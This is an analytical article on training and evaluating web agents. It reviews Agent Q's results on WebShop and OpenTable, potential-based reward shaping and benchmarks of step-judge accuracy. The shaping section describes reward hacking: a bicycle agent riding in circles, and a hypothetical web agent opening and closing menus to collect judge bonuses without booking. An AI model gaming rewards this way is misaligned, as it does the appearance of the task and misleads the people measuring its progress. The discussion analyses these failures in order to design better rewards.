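Other researchers can't work out in how many of Agent Q's training pairs the judge's ranking overrode the rollout values. Training with the judge did better on OpenTable than training without it. But the judge may have helped by overruling noisy rollouts, by separating actions with tied rollout values, or by choosing better actions to explore, and each explanation would call for a different improvement.

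### Step rewards that keep the best policy the same

There is a way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it works if each added reward is the change in some score Φ that depends only on the state. They call Φ a potential. When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as in Agent Q, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

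F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the booking, the state is the page plus its history, and Φ might be the share of the details that are correct so far. If setting the party size raises Φ from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent gets a bonus of 0.2. If it then changes the party size back, it loses 0.2, so making and undoing a change earns nothing overall. Φ must be zero once the attempt ends, so that the bonuses over a complete attempt add up to −Φ(start), whatever the agent did in between. This adds the same constant to the outcome reward of every attempt at the task, so the best policy doesn't change.

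An inaccurate potential Φ may slow learning, but it can't make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added step reward may favour a worse policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. *HarnessMDP* (2026) extends the guarantee to language-model agents with a fixed number of steps and potentials that can vary from step to step, but in its experiments it sets the potential to zero and rewards only the final result.

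*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a well-known failure from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start.

A bonus based on a judge's ranking can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent gets 0.1 every time it takes the judge's top-ranked action, plus 1 for a completed booking. A 14-step booking earns at most 2.4. An agent that opens and closes menus for 30 steps without booking anything can earn 3.0, because the judge has to rank some action first on every page. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about reward functions written by language models, where repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts. Even a one-time bonus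 may change which attempts the agent prefers.

Agent Q doesn't add up bonuses along an attempt, so it has no direct incentive to wander. Its mixture still falls outside the guarantee, because Q̂ differs between actions on the same page and can change their order. A potential turns each Q-value into Q(h, a) − Φ(h), which shifts the value of every action on the page by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. With exact Q-values, a potential would therefore not change any of Agent Q's pairs. Putta and colleagues have too few rollouts to trust the averages, so they want the judge to change some pairs, which means giving up the guarantee.

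A potential speeds up learning. If Φ equals the optimal value of each state, the agent can identify the best action from the next reward alone, without waiting for the attempt to end. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that has no bonuses but starts with Q-values based on the potential. In effect, the potential is a first guess that later evidence can correct, whereas the judge's weight in Agent Q's mixture stays fixed.

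*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) applies this to language models by turning their feedback into a potential. For a web agent, the judge would have to score pages on a fixed scale, as the judge in Koh and colleagues' search does. Ranks wouldn't work, because an action's rank depends on which other actions the policy proposed. The judge would also have to stay frozen during training, or the potential would have to meet the stricter rules for potentials that change.

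Xie and colleagues come close to this design. Their reward for a step is the change in a score that adds the outcome (1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 while unfinished) to the model's confidence in the work so far. Without discounting, the rewards for a solution add up to the outcome plus the final confidence minus the initial confidence. The final confidence isn't set to zero, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. In mathematics, a correct solution still always scores higher than a wrong one, because confidence can add at most 1, while right and wrong answers are 2 apart.

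On a website where the same action sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, the leftover confidence could change the best choice. Before subtracting the initial confidence, an action that succeeds 40% of the time and always ends with full confidence would have an expected total of 0.8, compared with 0 for one that succeeds 50% of the time and ends with no confidence.

### Using step scores in online reinforcement learning

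Agent Q collects attempts before training on them. In online reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks with its current policy, updates the policy from the results, and repeats. Putta and colleagues avoided online training because it takes many new attempts on a live site. Copies of websites make it more practical, and the model's step rankings might also be used there.

One simple method is to have the judge rank the action that the agent takes against the others that the policy proposed. With rank values of 1, 0.5 and 0, subtracting their average gives a step score u of +0.5, 0 or −0.5. Training then changes the probability of the action at step t in proportion to

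A_t = (R − R̄) + λ · u_t,

where R is the outcome of this attempt, R̄ is the average outcome of several attempts at the same task, and λ sets the judge's influence.

Suppose an attempt fails because the agent chose the wrong party size at step 6, R̄ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4. If the judge ranked that action last, the action gets −0.7, while a top-ranked action elsewhere in the attempt gets −0.3. The failure still counts against the good steps, but less than against the mistake. With λ above 1, training would make top-ranked steps in this failed attempt more likely, so the judge's rankings could outweigh the result. Because u_t affects only the action at step t, the agent gains nothing by extending the attempt. If the training method also credited earlier actions with later step scores, as it does with ordinary rewards, the menu-opening problem would return.

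*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores for continual learning without changing the model's weights. After each attempt, a language model reviews the outcome of each web action and scores the action from −3 to +3. The sign shows whether the action was useful or harmful, and the size shows how certain the model is. An action gets 0 if it had no real effect or the agent immediately undid it. The scale mixes up importance and confidence, so a trivial but certainly useful click gets +3, while a decisive click may get +1 if the model is unsure about it.

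Other online systems judge only the whole attempt. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the agent also gets a negative reward if repeated formatting errors end the attempt. A typical training run uses 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545. At the same price per call, judging every step of 14-step attempts would cost about $7,600, and ranking five proposals at every step by repeated removal would cost about $30,500. Calls about a single step might be shorter and cheaper, however.

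To reduce the cost, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. The same approach could produce a cheaper step judge, but that judge would also learn the larger model's mistakes about individual steps.

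## What the Agent Q experiments showed

Putta and colleagues tested Agent Q on the simulated store WebShop and the live OpenTable site. Their models date from 2024 and current agents start from much higher scores, so the gain from each part of the method matters more today than the overall scores.

### WebShop: a large gain from search, a small one from training

The WebShop agent was xLAM, whose developers had already trained it on demonstrations from the store. Putta and colleagues trained it further on 11,000 tasks, tested it on the other 1,087, and compared Agent Q with two simpler methods. In fine-tuning on successes, the agent makes many attempts and the model learns to imitate only the successful ones. Outcome-only DPO trains the model on pairs of whole attempts, one successful and one failed.

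| Training | One attempt | With tree search at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond xLAM's own | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 31.3% | not given |
| Outcome-only DPO | 40.6% or 37.5% | not given |
| Agent Q | 0.9 points above outcome-only DPO | 50.5% |
| Average person | 50.0% | |

The paper gives the outcome-only DPO score as 40.6% in the text but 37.5% in a figure caption. The 40.6% figure is probably right, because Putta and colleagues also give it in the text of the workshop version. That would put Agent Q's training at 41.5%. The workshop version reports slightly higher scores for step-level training, with 42.0% for three proposals per page and 42.4% for five.

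On WebShop, step-level training scored 0.9 points higher than outcome-only DPO, a difference of about ten tasks out of 1,087. The standard error on the difference between two success rates near 40% is about 2.1 points if the two tests are independent, so this gain is no good evidence that step-level training works better there. The agent's half-point lead over the average person is about five tasks.

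Search raised the original xLAM's success rate by 19.8 points, and Agent Q's training then added only 2.1 more. But repeated separate attempts did about as well as tree search. In the workshop version, Putta and colleagues ran eight attempts per task and counted the task as solved if any of them succeeded. The resulting success rate was close to the average person's 50.0%.

If every attempt had an independent 28.6% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on 93% of tasks. The actual figure is much lower, so the agent fails some tasks nearly every time. One likely reason is that it tends to choose from the first page of search results on every attempt.

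Outcome-only DPO raised the one-attempt score by 12 points but the eight-attempt score by only 0.2. Training seems mostly to have taught the agent to do on the first try what it could already do within eight. That would also explain why training added so little once the agent could search.

### OpenTable: where the 63 points came from

Putta and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, for the OpenTable experiments. A program generated the booking requests by combining restaurant names, dates, times and user details.

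| Training | Success | Gain over the row above | Share of the 63.1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | | |
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% | 48.6 | 77% |
| Outcome-only DPO | 71.8% | 4.6 | 7% |
| DPO with search values, no judge | 75.2% | 3.4 | 5% |
| DPO with search values and the judge's rankings | 81.7% | 6.5 | 10% |
| The same model with tree search at test time | 95.4% | 13.7 | |

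The agent's success rate rose from 18.6% to 81.7%, and more than three quarters of that gain came from fine-tuning on successful attempts, before the agent had learned anything from step rankings. This fine-tuning was enough to overtake GPT-4o, which scored 62.6% without training. MultiOn, the company behind the agent, announced the full rise as a 340% jump after one day of data collection. Its announcement lists guided search, self-critique and DPO as the key components, and does not mention that fine-tuning on successful attempts produced most of the gain.

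Fine-tuning on successful runs raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points on OpenTable and 2.7 on WebShop. In the workshop version, Putta and colleagues suggest that it helped little on WebShop because xLAM had already been trained on demonstrations from the site. Llama had no such training for OpenTable, so some of its early gain may have come from learning the command format and the usual order of steps in a booking.

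The 10% share somewhat understates the judge's contribution, because the easy failures were already gone when its rankings were added. Outcome-only DPO removed 14% of the failures that remained at that stage, adding search values removed 12% of the rest, and adding the judge's rankings removed 26% of those still left.

The split also depends on the order of the rows. According to the workshop version, both models trained on search data started from the fine-tuned model rather than from the outcome-only DPO model, so the 3.4 points are a difference between two separately trained models. There is also no result for the judge's rankings without search values. If the rankings alone had reached 80%, the rollouts would have added almost nothing to the training pairs, whereas a result of 70% would have meant that the judge was useful only as a supplement to real outcomes.

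The last row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others, because a search makes several attempts where the other rows allow one. If the search also gets its outcome rewards from GPT-4V at test time, the agent can keep trying until the evaluator that will grade it accepts a booking. With a perfect check to identify a correct booking, two independent attempts at 81.7% each would succeed 97% of the time. The 95.4% therefore doesn't show that a tree was necessary, and on a live site the agent may have made several real reservations to get one right.

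### Does task length explain the difference?

Step-level training beat outcome-only DPO by 9.9 points on OpenTable but by only 0.9 on WebShop. Putta and colleagues attribute the difference to task length. OpenTable bookings take about twice as many steps as WebShop tasks, and on short tasks the model can learn from outcomes alone which steps mattered.

This only roughly fits the arithmetic of credit assignment. In the toy booking, halving the number of steps less than doubled the chance that a given step in a failed attempt was wrong, but the measured gains on the two sites differ by a factor of eleven.

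The two experiments also differed in more than task length. They used different base models, and the judge shared a base model with the policy only on OpenTable. WebShop gives partial credit at the end of an attempt, which is more informative than a 0 or a 1. The workshop version offers another explanation, that Llama proposed more varied actions on OpenTable, so the search produced more informative pairs. Much of the judge's benefit may have come from spotting clicks on the wrong element, an error that can occur in a task of any length. A cleaner test would compare short and long tasks using one model on one site.

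Chen and colleagues later found some evidence for step labels on long tasks. They trained agents with KTO, which learns from single examples marked good or bad instead of from pairs. At first, they gave every action the label of its whole attempt. As a result, 39% of the labels on Online-Mind2Web and 27% on a set of Taobao shopping tasks conflicted, because the same action on the same page had appeared in both a successful attempt and a failed one.

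Replacing these with step labels from a tree of merged attempts raised success from 27.1% to 34.4% on Online-Mind2Web and from 72.9% to 77.6% on Taobao. The untrained agents took about 13 and 14 steps per task, close to the number in an OpenTable booking. The first gain is about 22 tasks out of 300, near the limit of what chance could explain, and the second is only two or three out of 50. The labels didn't come from an agent ranking its own proposals, so the result supports step labels in general more than self-judgement.

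### Who decided that a booking had succeeded

In the workshop version, Putta and colleagues describe their method as improving web agents "with limited human supervision". No one had to label individual steps. But training also relied on success conditions written by people and on GPT-4V, a proprietary model from another company, to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. Putta and colleagues also tried Llama as the judge, but found it less accurate than GPT-4V when people checked the verdicts.

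The self-critique only ranked steps. To judge whether the booking had worked, the researchers needed a stronger model that could see the page, and people to confirm that this model was reliable. With only Llama, they would have trained on less accurate judgments of success, and the 600 "successful" attempts behind the biggest gain would have included more failures.

GPT-4V supplied both the training reward and the reported success rates, so a consistent mistake in its judgments could raise the score without improving the bookings. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4V agreed with people. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) later tested similar automatic judges on live websites, and the best one agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts. Its errors partly cancelled out, so its success rates differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points.

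A constant error would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods. But a gap of 3.8 points is larger than the 3.4 points that search values added on OpenTable. A difference of this size could arise solely because the evaluator scored one trained model slightly more leniently than another.

In the workshop version, GPT-4V checks each condition for a successful booking separately, but the published score combines them. With a breakdown by type of error, readers could check whether the judge's rankings reduced wrong dates and times, as the workshop version's account of wrong-element clicks would predict. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) reports both task completion and the share of constraints met for booking sites. One agent in its test completed none of its Booking.com tasks but still met 55.6% of the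 constraints, and another completed 50.0% and met 89.2%.

### One site, and an unknown number of tasks

Putta and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of OpenTable test tasks. The table below shows how many test tasks each model would have needed for the gain to be statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent.

| Comparison | Gain | Tasks needed per model |
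|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only DPO against fine-tuning | 4.6 | about 770 |
| Search values against outcome-only DPO | 3.4 | about 1,300 |
| Judge's rankings added to search values | 6.5 | about 310 |
| Full training against outcome-only DPO | 9.9 | about 140 |

With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's contribution would run from −1.5 to 14.5 points. The gain from fine-tuning is statistically reliable at any plausible test size. The combined gain from step-level training is fairly reliable, but how it divides between search and judge is much less certain. These figures account only for chance variation in the test tasks, and training the same model twice on different attempts would add further variation.

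Testing on a live site also adds noise. If the researchers tested one model on an ordinary Tuesday and another just before a holiday weekend, the second had fewer free tables to book. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Guides That Cause Actions*, note that both sites and judge models change between runs, so the same trained model rarely gets the same score twice.

Agent Q was both trained and tested on OpenTable bookings, so the results also don't show whether it became better at using websites in general or only at using OpenTable's booking form. A test on another reservation site would have helped to distinguish the two.

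### Later tests

No one appears to have independently replicated the full Agent Q method on OpenTable. An open-source implementation, *agentq*, includes the tree search and a command for generating DPO pairs, but its documentation gives no success rates.

*AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to retesting the benchmark. Putta and colleagues had not released the original test, so Liu and colleagues wrote 200 new requests modelled on the Cecconi's example, ran their own agent on the live site and had people grade the results. The agent succeeded on 96.2%. That isn't a whole number of tasks out of 200, so the score may average several runs or leave some tasks out. Liu and colleagues compare it with Agent Q's 81.7% from the earlier paper, but the two agents were tested with different requests, dates and graders.

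AutoGLM instead uses a planner that describes the element it wants, such as "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and a second model that finds it on the page. The planner learns through online reinforcement learning on tasks of increasing difficulty. On WebArena-Lite, adding the second model raised the score of an untrained GPT-4 model with vision from 18.8% to 36.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute most errors of current agents to picking the wrong element, which is also the kind of mistake that Agent Q's judge reportedly caught. Using a separate model to find elements may therefore fix many of those mistakes more directly than ranking the steps afterwards.

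Several of the Agent Q researchers later built *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), a test that replaces eleven live websites with fixed copies, including an OpenTable copy called OpenDining. For tasks that change a site's data, such as making a booking, a program compares the data before and after, so no language model has to judge whether the task succeeded. They argue that changing data and layouts make reproducible evaluation on real sites nearly impossible, which also applies to their own earlier experiment.

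People completed 96.4% of the 112 REAL tasks. With the standard agent software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of any model at 41.1%, while GPT-4o completed 14.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 10.7%. Garg and colleagues expect search and training in the style of Agent Q to raise these scores, but report no result for an agent trained that way. Testing an Agent Q model on OpenDining, which has a known number of tasks and uses a program as the grader, would answer most of the objections to the original result.

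The 41.1% figure is now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.7%. It also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking twice, at 41.1% and 71.8%, so differences in tasks or set-up must explain much of the apparent progress. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Claude's computer-use agent completed 77.8% to 93.3% of tasks on each of ten sites, from email to food ordering. The tasks differ from Agent Q's, but general-purpose agents now reach success rates on many kinds of site that Agent Q reached in 2024 only on the site it was trained for.

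Two later projects tested related methods and got more encouraging results from preference training. *MCTS-EP* (2025) combines tree search with DPO, and adding DPO raised its average WebShop reward from 0.68 to 0.81. This larger gain is not directly comparable to Agent Q's 2.1 points on top of search, because average reward includes partial credit and can rise without more tasks being fully correct.

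Chen and colleagues also began by fine-tuning their agents on demonstrations. On the 50 Taobao tasks, success rose from 36.7% to 70.3% with fine-tuning and to 78.6% with their full method, so fine-tuning contributed 80% of the gain, almost the same share as on OpenTable. On Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 sites, success rose from 26.8% to 31.8% with fine-tuning and to 38.4% with the full method, so fine-tuning contributed only 43%. Imitation may help more when all the tasks are on one site and follow similar routes. If so, step rankings had relatively little left to add on OpenTable, and their share of the gain could be larger on a more varied set of sites.

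## How accurate the step rankings are

Agent Q's results show how much the agent improved, but not how often its judge picked the right action. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) points out that Agent Q and similar methods don't check their judgments directly and rely on the rise in success rate instead. An agent can improve even when many of the rankings are wrong, so measuring the judge's accuracy requires a separate test.

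### One reference action and four rejected ones

Two benchmarks test step judgments in the same basic way. Each item is one step of a task, with five possible next actions. One is the reference action, taken from a successful attempt. Language models proposed the other four, and the researchers rejected them as wrong. The judge is correct if it prefers the reference action.

*Web-Shepherd* introduced the first benchmark, WebRewardBench, in 2025. The benchmark has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and 69 come from WebArena.

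*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second benchmark, WebPRMBench, which has 1,150 steps. It also has 707 steps from Mind2Web, and adds 201 from WebArena, 212 from WorkArena (tasks in office software) and 30 from AssistantBench (research questions on the open web). Annotators checked that the reference actions follow the shortest working route and removed any detours.

There are three ways to score a judge:

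- *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs, each made of a reference action and one rejected action, in which the judge prefers the reference. Guessing scores 50%.
- *Best-of-five accuracy* is the share of steps on which the reference action beats all four others. A judge that ranks the five at random scores 20%, and one that flips a coin for each pair scores 6%.
- *Whole-trajectory accuracy* is the share of tasks in which the judge puts the reference action first at every step.

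A judge that always ranks the reference action second out of five has a pairwise accuracy of 75% and a best-of-five accuracy of zero. Best-of-five accuracy is more relevant to search, because the agent usually acts on the judge's first choice.

### Early prompted judges

The table shows how two OpenAI models, neither trained as a judge, performed on WebRewardBench in 2025. They read the page as text and scored each action separately. The totals combine the published percentages for the benchmark's four parts.

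| Judge | Reference action first | Every step right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 12% | 2 of 220 tasks |
| GPT-4o-mini, its own checklist | 31% | 9 of 220 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reference checklist | 41% | 22 of 220 |
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 32% | 10 of 220 |
| GPT-4o, its own checklist | 36% | 10 of 220 |
| GPT-4o, reference checklist | 51% | 22 of 220 |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than random ranking. One possible reason is that a tie for first place may not count as correct. Ties could occur because the judge gave each action a whole-number score from 1 to 5, averaged over five samples. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini was one of the three models that supplied the rejected actions, so it may have rated its own proposals too highly.

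The reference checklist helped both models a lot, but it comes with the benchmark, and an agent on a new task has to write its own. With its own checklist, GPT-4o gained less than five points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than GPT-4o, ranking the reference action first on 39% and 32% of steps when given the reference checklist.

Without a checklist, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 32% to 16% when it had to label each action "helpful", "neutral" or "not helpful" instead of using the five-point scale. Adding a screenshot to the text lowered its accuracy from 32% to 23% without a checklist and from 51% to 43% with the reference checklist.

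If a judge is right on 51% of steps and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a 3.5-step task right about 9% of the time, close to the 10% that GPT-4o achieved. For a 14-step booking, the chance falls below one in 10,000. An agent can often recover from a poor choice, so it doesn't always need every step ranked correctly, but a judge this inaccurate will almost certainly misrank at least one step in a long task.

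### The 2026 scores

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini score much higher on WebPRMBench, where the judge compares the reference action with each rejected action in turn. Their best-of-five accuracy on its Mind2Web steps is 53% and 51%, compared with 31% and 13% on WebRewardBench's Mind2Web steps without a checklist. The three Mind2Web subsets have the same numbers of steps in both benchmarks, so the pages are probably the same, though the rejected actions may differ. Much of the improvement probably comes from comparing actions instead of scoring them separately, though the WebPRMBench judge also reads the reason given for each action.

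*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) contains the most recent comparison. It leaves out the Mind2Web steps because the paper's own trained judges had learned from similar data. The table also includes older models' scores on the same three sets, taken from Zhang and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are averages that weight each set equally, and the last pools all 443 steps.

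| Prompted judge | Pairwise | Best-of-five | Best-of-five, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 58.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.9% | 68.7% | 66.8% |

Agent Q started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct on OpenTable, so that model's row is the closest thing to a measurement of Agent Q's self-judge. The model put the reference action first on about half of the steps. Agent Q's judge may have done better or worse, because it ranked its own proposals by repeated removal and worked on a single site where the same few pages recurred.

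Gemini 3.7 Flash leads in the equal average only because the 30 AssistantBench steps count for a third of it. Gemini got 22 of them right, GPT-5 got 19 and Claude got 18. When all the steps are pooled and count equally, Gemini comes last of the three. The standard error on each pooled score is about 2.2 percentage points, so these scores don't reliably rank the three models. Peng and colleagues copied GPT-5's scores from the earlier paper instead of running the model.

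Prompted judges have therefore improved by six or seven points since GPT-4o at picking the best of five actions, but not at comparing pairs. None of these judges is the strongest model of late 2026, and no WebPRMBench scores for later models seem to be available. The one result for a newer judge is indirect. Peng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check 10,000 pairs of actions for a training set, and its first verdict matched the label on 95.3% of them. No other prompted judge did the same check, so it isn't clear how much of that agreement is due to a better model and how much to easier pairs.

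### Mistakes cluster on certain pages

If a judge preferred the reference action to a rejected one in 82.5% of comparisons and its errors were independent, it would rank the reference above all four rejected actions on 0.825⁴, or about 46%, of steps. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini did so on 66% to 69% of steps, so each model's errors must cluster on particular steps. GPT-5 makes an average of 0.70 errors per step, but it makes them on only 33% of steps. On those steps, it prefers about two of the four rejected actions to the reference.

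Some clustering of errors is unavoidable because all four comparisons involve the same reference action. If the judge underrates that action, it will probably get several comparisons wrong. Suppose the judge in effect gives each action a score with an independent, normally distributed error. A judge with 82.5% pairwise accuracy would then get all four comparisons right about 60% of the time. The models' actual rates are even higher, which suggests that some pages are much harder for them than others.

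The numbers closely match a simple model in which a judge is always right on two thirds of the pages and flips a coin for every comparison on the rest. Such a judge would have a pairwise accuracy of 83% and a best-of-five accuracy of 69%. Its rankings would be a reliable source of step rewards on most pages but would carry no information on the others, and their format would not show which pages those were.

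A search could find some of the judge's ranking errors by running the same query several times, since answers that keep changing suggest that the ranking is unreliable. It would still miss errors on pages that the judge consistently misreads.

### Some rejected actions are also right

The benchmarks count any preference for a rejected action as an error, which is fair only if the rejected action is worse. On a booking form, the reference attempt may set the party size first, while another good attempt opens the time menu first. *Web-Shepherd* describes rules for removing such alternatives from the rejected actions. Under these rules, for example, clicking a search box and typing into it can both be valid. But an action on a different element generally counts as wrong unless it is equivalent to the reference action, so opening the time menu could easily be rejected.

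Peng and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen pairs from the data used to train the judge in *WebArbiter* and found that the rejected action was a valid alternative in 30 of them. The true share could be from about 21% to 39%. In the same check of 100 pairs from their own dataset, they found 12 valid alternatives. They were presenting that dataset as an improvement, so an independent audit would be more convincing.

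Those 12 had also passed a check by GPT-5.6 Sol, which discarded a pair only if it disagreed with the label five times in a row. It removed 179 of the 10,000 pairs. A judge choosing between two good actions will pick the reference fairly often, so its agreement with the label is weak evidence that the other action is bad.

The audit covered training data, and the benchmarks are probably cleaner. In both, people checked the rejected actions by hand after the rules had filtered them. No one seems to have published an audit of what remains, but it is possible to work out how much a given share of mislabelled actions would matter. Suppose a perfect judge chooses at random among equally good actions, and the valid alternatives are spread evenly over the steps:

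| Rejected actions that are equally good | Highest pairwise accuracy | Highest best-of-five accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 90% |
| 12% | 94% | 79% |
| 30% | 85% | 55% |

WebPRMBench can't have a 30% error rate spread evenly over its steps, because a perfect judge would then score only about 55% on best-of-five, and the prompted judges already score well above that. With a 12% error rate, a perfect judge would still appear to fail on 21% of steps. GPT-5 fails on roughly 33%, so more than half of its apparent mistakes could be harmless.

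Valid alternatives may also be concentrated on certain pages, which would raise the best-of-five limit. A form with four empty fields can offer four good next actions, while a page with a single relevant link offers one. This gives a second explanation for the clustering, because several of the five actions may be equally good on some of the pages where judges seem to choose at random. People would have to review the steps that the judges got wrong to tell real confusion from a choice between equally good actions.

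### Judging its own actions on live tasks

*Web-Shepherd* also tested judges while an agent worked on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. At each step, the policy proposed five actions, the judge chose one, and the agent carried it out. The agent did not build a search tree or backtrack. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, but their judge compared actions in pairs in a knockout tournament. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every row below.

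| Policy | How the judge chose | Without a judge | With the judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Separate scores, no checklist | 23.6% | 15.8% | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Separate scores with a checklist | 23.6% | 24.2% | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Tournament | 23.5% | 24.5% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Separate scores with a checklist | 31.5% | 26.7% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | Tournament | 31.9% | 33.0% | +1.1 |

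In the first three rows, the model judges its own steps, and this didn't clearly help in any of them. In the first row, the model completed 13 fewer tasks with the judge than without it. This fits the benchmark result, where GPT-4o-mini without a checklist picked the reference action less often than a random choice would. When the judge had a checklist, the model gained one task.

With only 165 tasks, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points for a success rate near 24%, and about 4.5 points for the difference between two separate runs. A one-point gain is therefore indistinguishable from zero. Even the 7.9-point loss is not quite significant at the 5% level if one treats the runs as independent.

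The two papers seem to disagree about whether GPT-4o-mini can help the stronger GPT-4o, which lost 4.9 points in one and gained 1.1 in the other. Chance could explain the gap. The papers also used different judging formats, and comparisons may work better than separate scores.

The tournament figures also give the five sites equal weight, although the sites have different numbers of tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the no-judge results from the earlier paper. Their own site-by-site percentages with GPT-4o-mini as judge are consistent with a total of about 155 tasks, so the results with and without a judge may not cover the same tasks.

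Self-judging failed to help because GPT-4o-mini didn't recognise the better actions among its own proposals. *Web-Shepherd* trained a judge for this purpose, which raised GPT-4o-mini to 34.5% by choosing among its proposals in the same way. Stronger models may be better at recognising good actions, but neither paper tested a self-judge stronger than GPT-4o-mini on these tasks.

### How accurate a judge has to be

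How much accuracy matters depends on what the agent does with the judgments. In the test on 200 VisualWebArena tasks that showed the benefit of averaging, Koh and colleagues also tried a weaker judge:

| Judge | Success | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% | |
| GPT-4o, one judgment per page | 28.5% | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-34B, average of 20 | 30.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 | 37.0% | 12.5 |
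| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% | 19.0 |

LLaVA-34B, an open model, can take only one image, so it judged the latest screenshot without the earlier ones. Averaging 20 of its judgments worked about as well as using a single judgment from GPT-4o. One GPT-4o judgment per page produced about a fifth of the gain that the success check did, and averaging 20 produced about two thirds. The improvement from no search to search with averaged GPT-4o judgments is too large to plausibly be chance. The further improvement with the success check, from 37.0% to 43.5%, is only 13 tasks and could be chance.

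Because the success check ignores partial progress, a judge that accurately estimated the chance of success from every page might do better than 43.5%.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the judge's accuracy on two tasks, writing database queries and writing short programs to solve school mathematics problems. They built an artificial judge that had access to the right answer. It returned the correct score s with probability τ and the reversed score 1 − s otherwise. They then compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete answers and the judge picks one.

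Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking when τ was 0.8 or below. At 0.9, its performance rose sharply and overtook that of re-ranking. With real language models as judges, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking and performed barely better.

A search is sensitive to the judge's errors because it uses the judge to score many pages and follows the highest scores. Suppose an agent visits 20 pages, all of them dead ends, and the judge independently mistakes each for a success 10% of the time. The chance that it mistakes at least one for a success is 88%. With a 1% error rate, the chance is 18%.

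Chen and colleagues also measured how well real judges could pick the right program from a pair of right and wrong ones. CodeLlama-13B, judging programs it had written itself, was close to chance on two sets of database questions, at 58% and 49%, and reached 62% on the mathematics problems. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model judging the same programs, scored about 76% on both database sets and 94% on the mathematics. Showing the judges the results of running the programs raised accuracy by up to 30 points on database queries and 8 on mathematics.

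The 90% threshold probably doesn't apply to web tasks as a fixed number. GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy is about 85% on WebPRMBench's WebArena steps, yet the tree search that used it as a judge scored 37.0% on VisualWebArena. Picking the best of several complete attempts scored about 30%. The GPT-4o judge had access to each page after the click, which should make its task easier than the benchmark's. Its errors were also milder than those of the artificial judge, which turned a perfect score into a zero.

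### Judges of finished attempts

Judging a finished attempt should be easier than judging a step, because the judge can see how everything turned out. Lù and colleagues tested how well models judge finished attempts, using 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the attempts as successes or failures. A second expert relabelled some of them and agreed with the first on 89.3%, which gives a rough idea of how much of a model's disagreement with the experts could be due to unclear tasks.

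The researchers reported precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted. The most precise of the 12 language-model judges, GPT-4o with the final page as text, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The benchmarks' own checking programs had a higher precision, 83.8%, but they rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful.

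A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A judge that accepts 83% of successes and 15% of failures has a precision of 38% when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, 70% when it succeeds 30% of the time, and 96% when it succeeds 80% of the time. The set of "successful" attempts an agent learns from is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the agent fails most often. Agent Q's GPT-4V judge had explicit conditions for each booking, which probably made it more accurate than these general-purpose judges.

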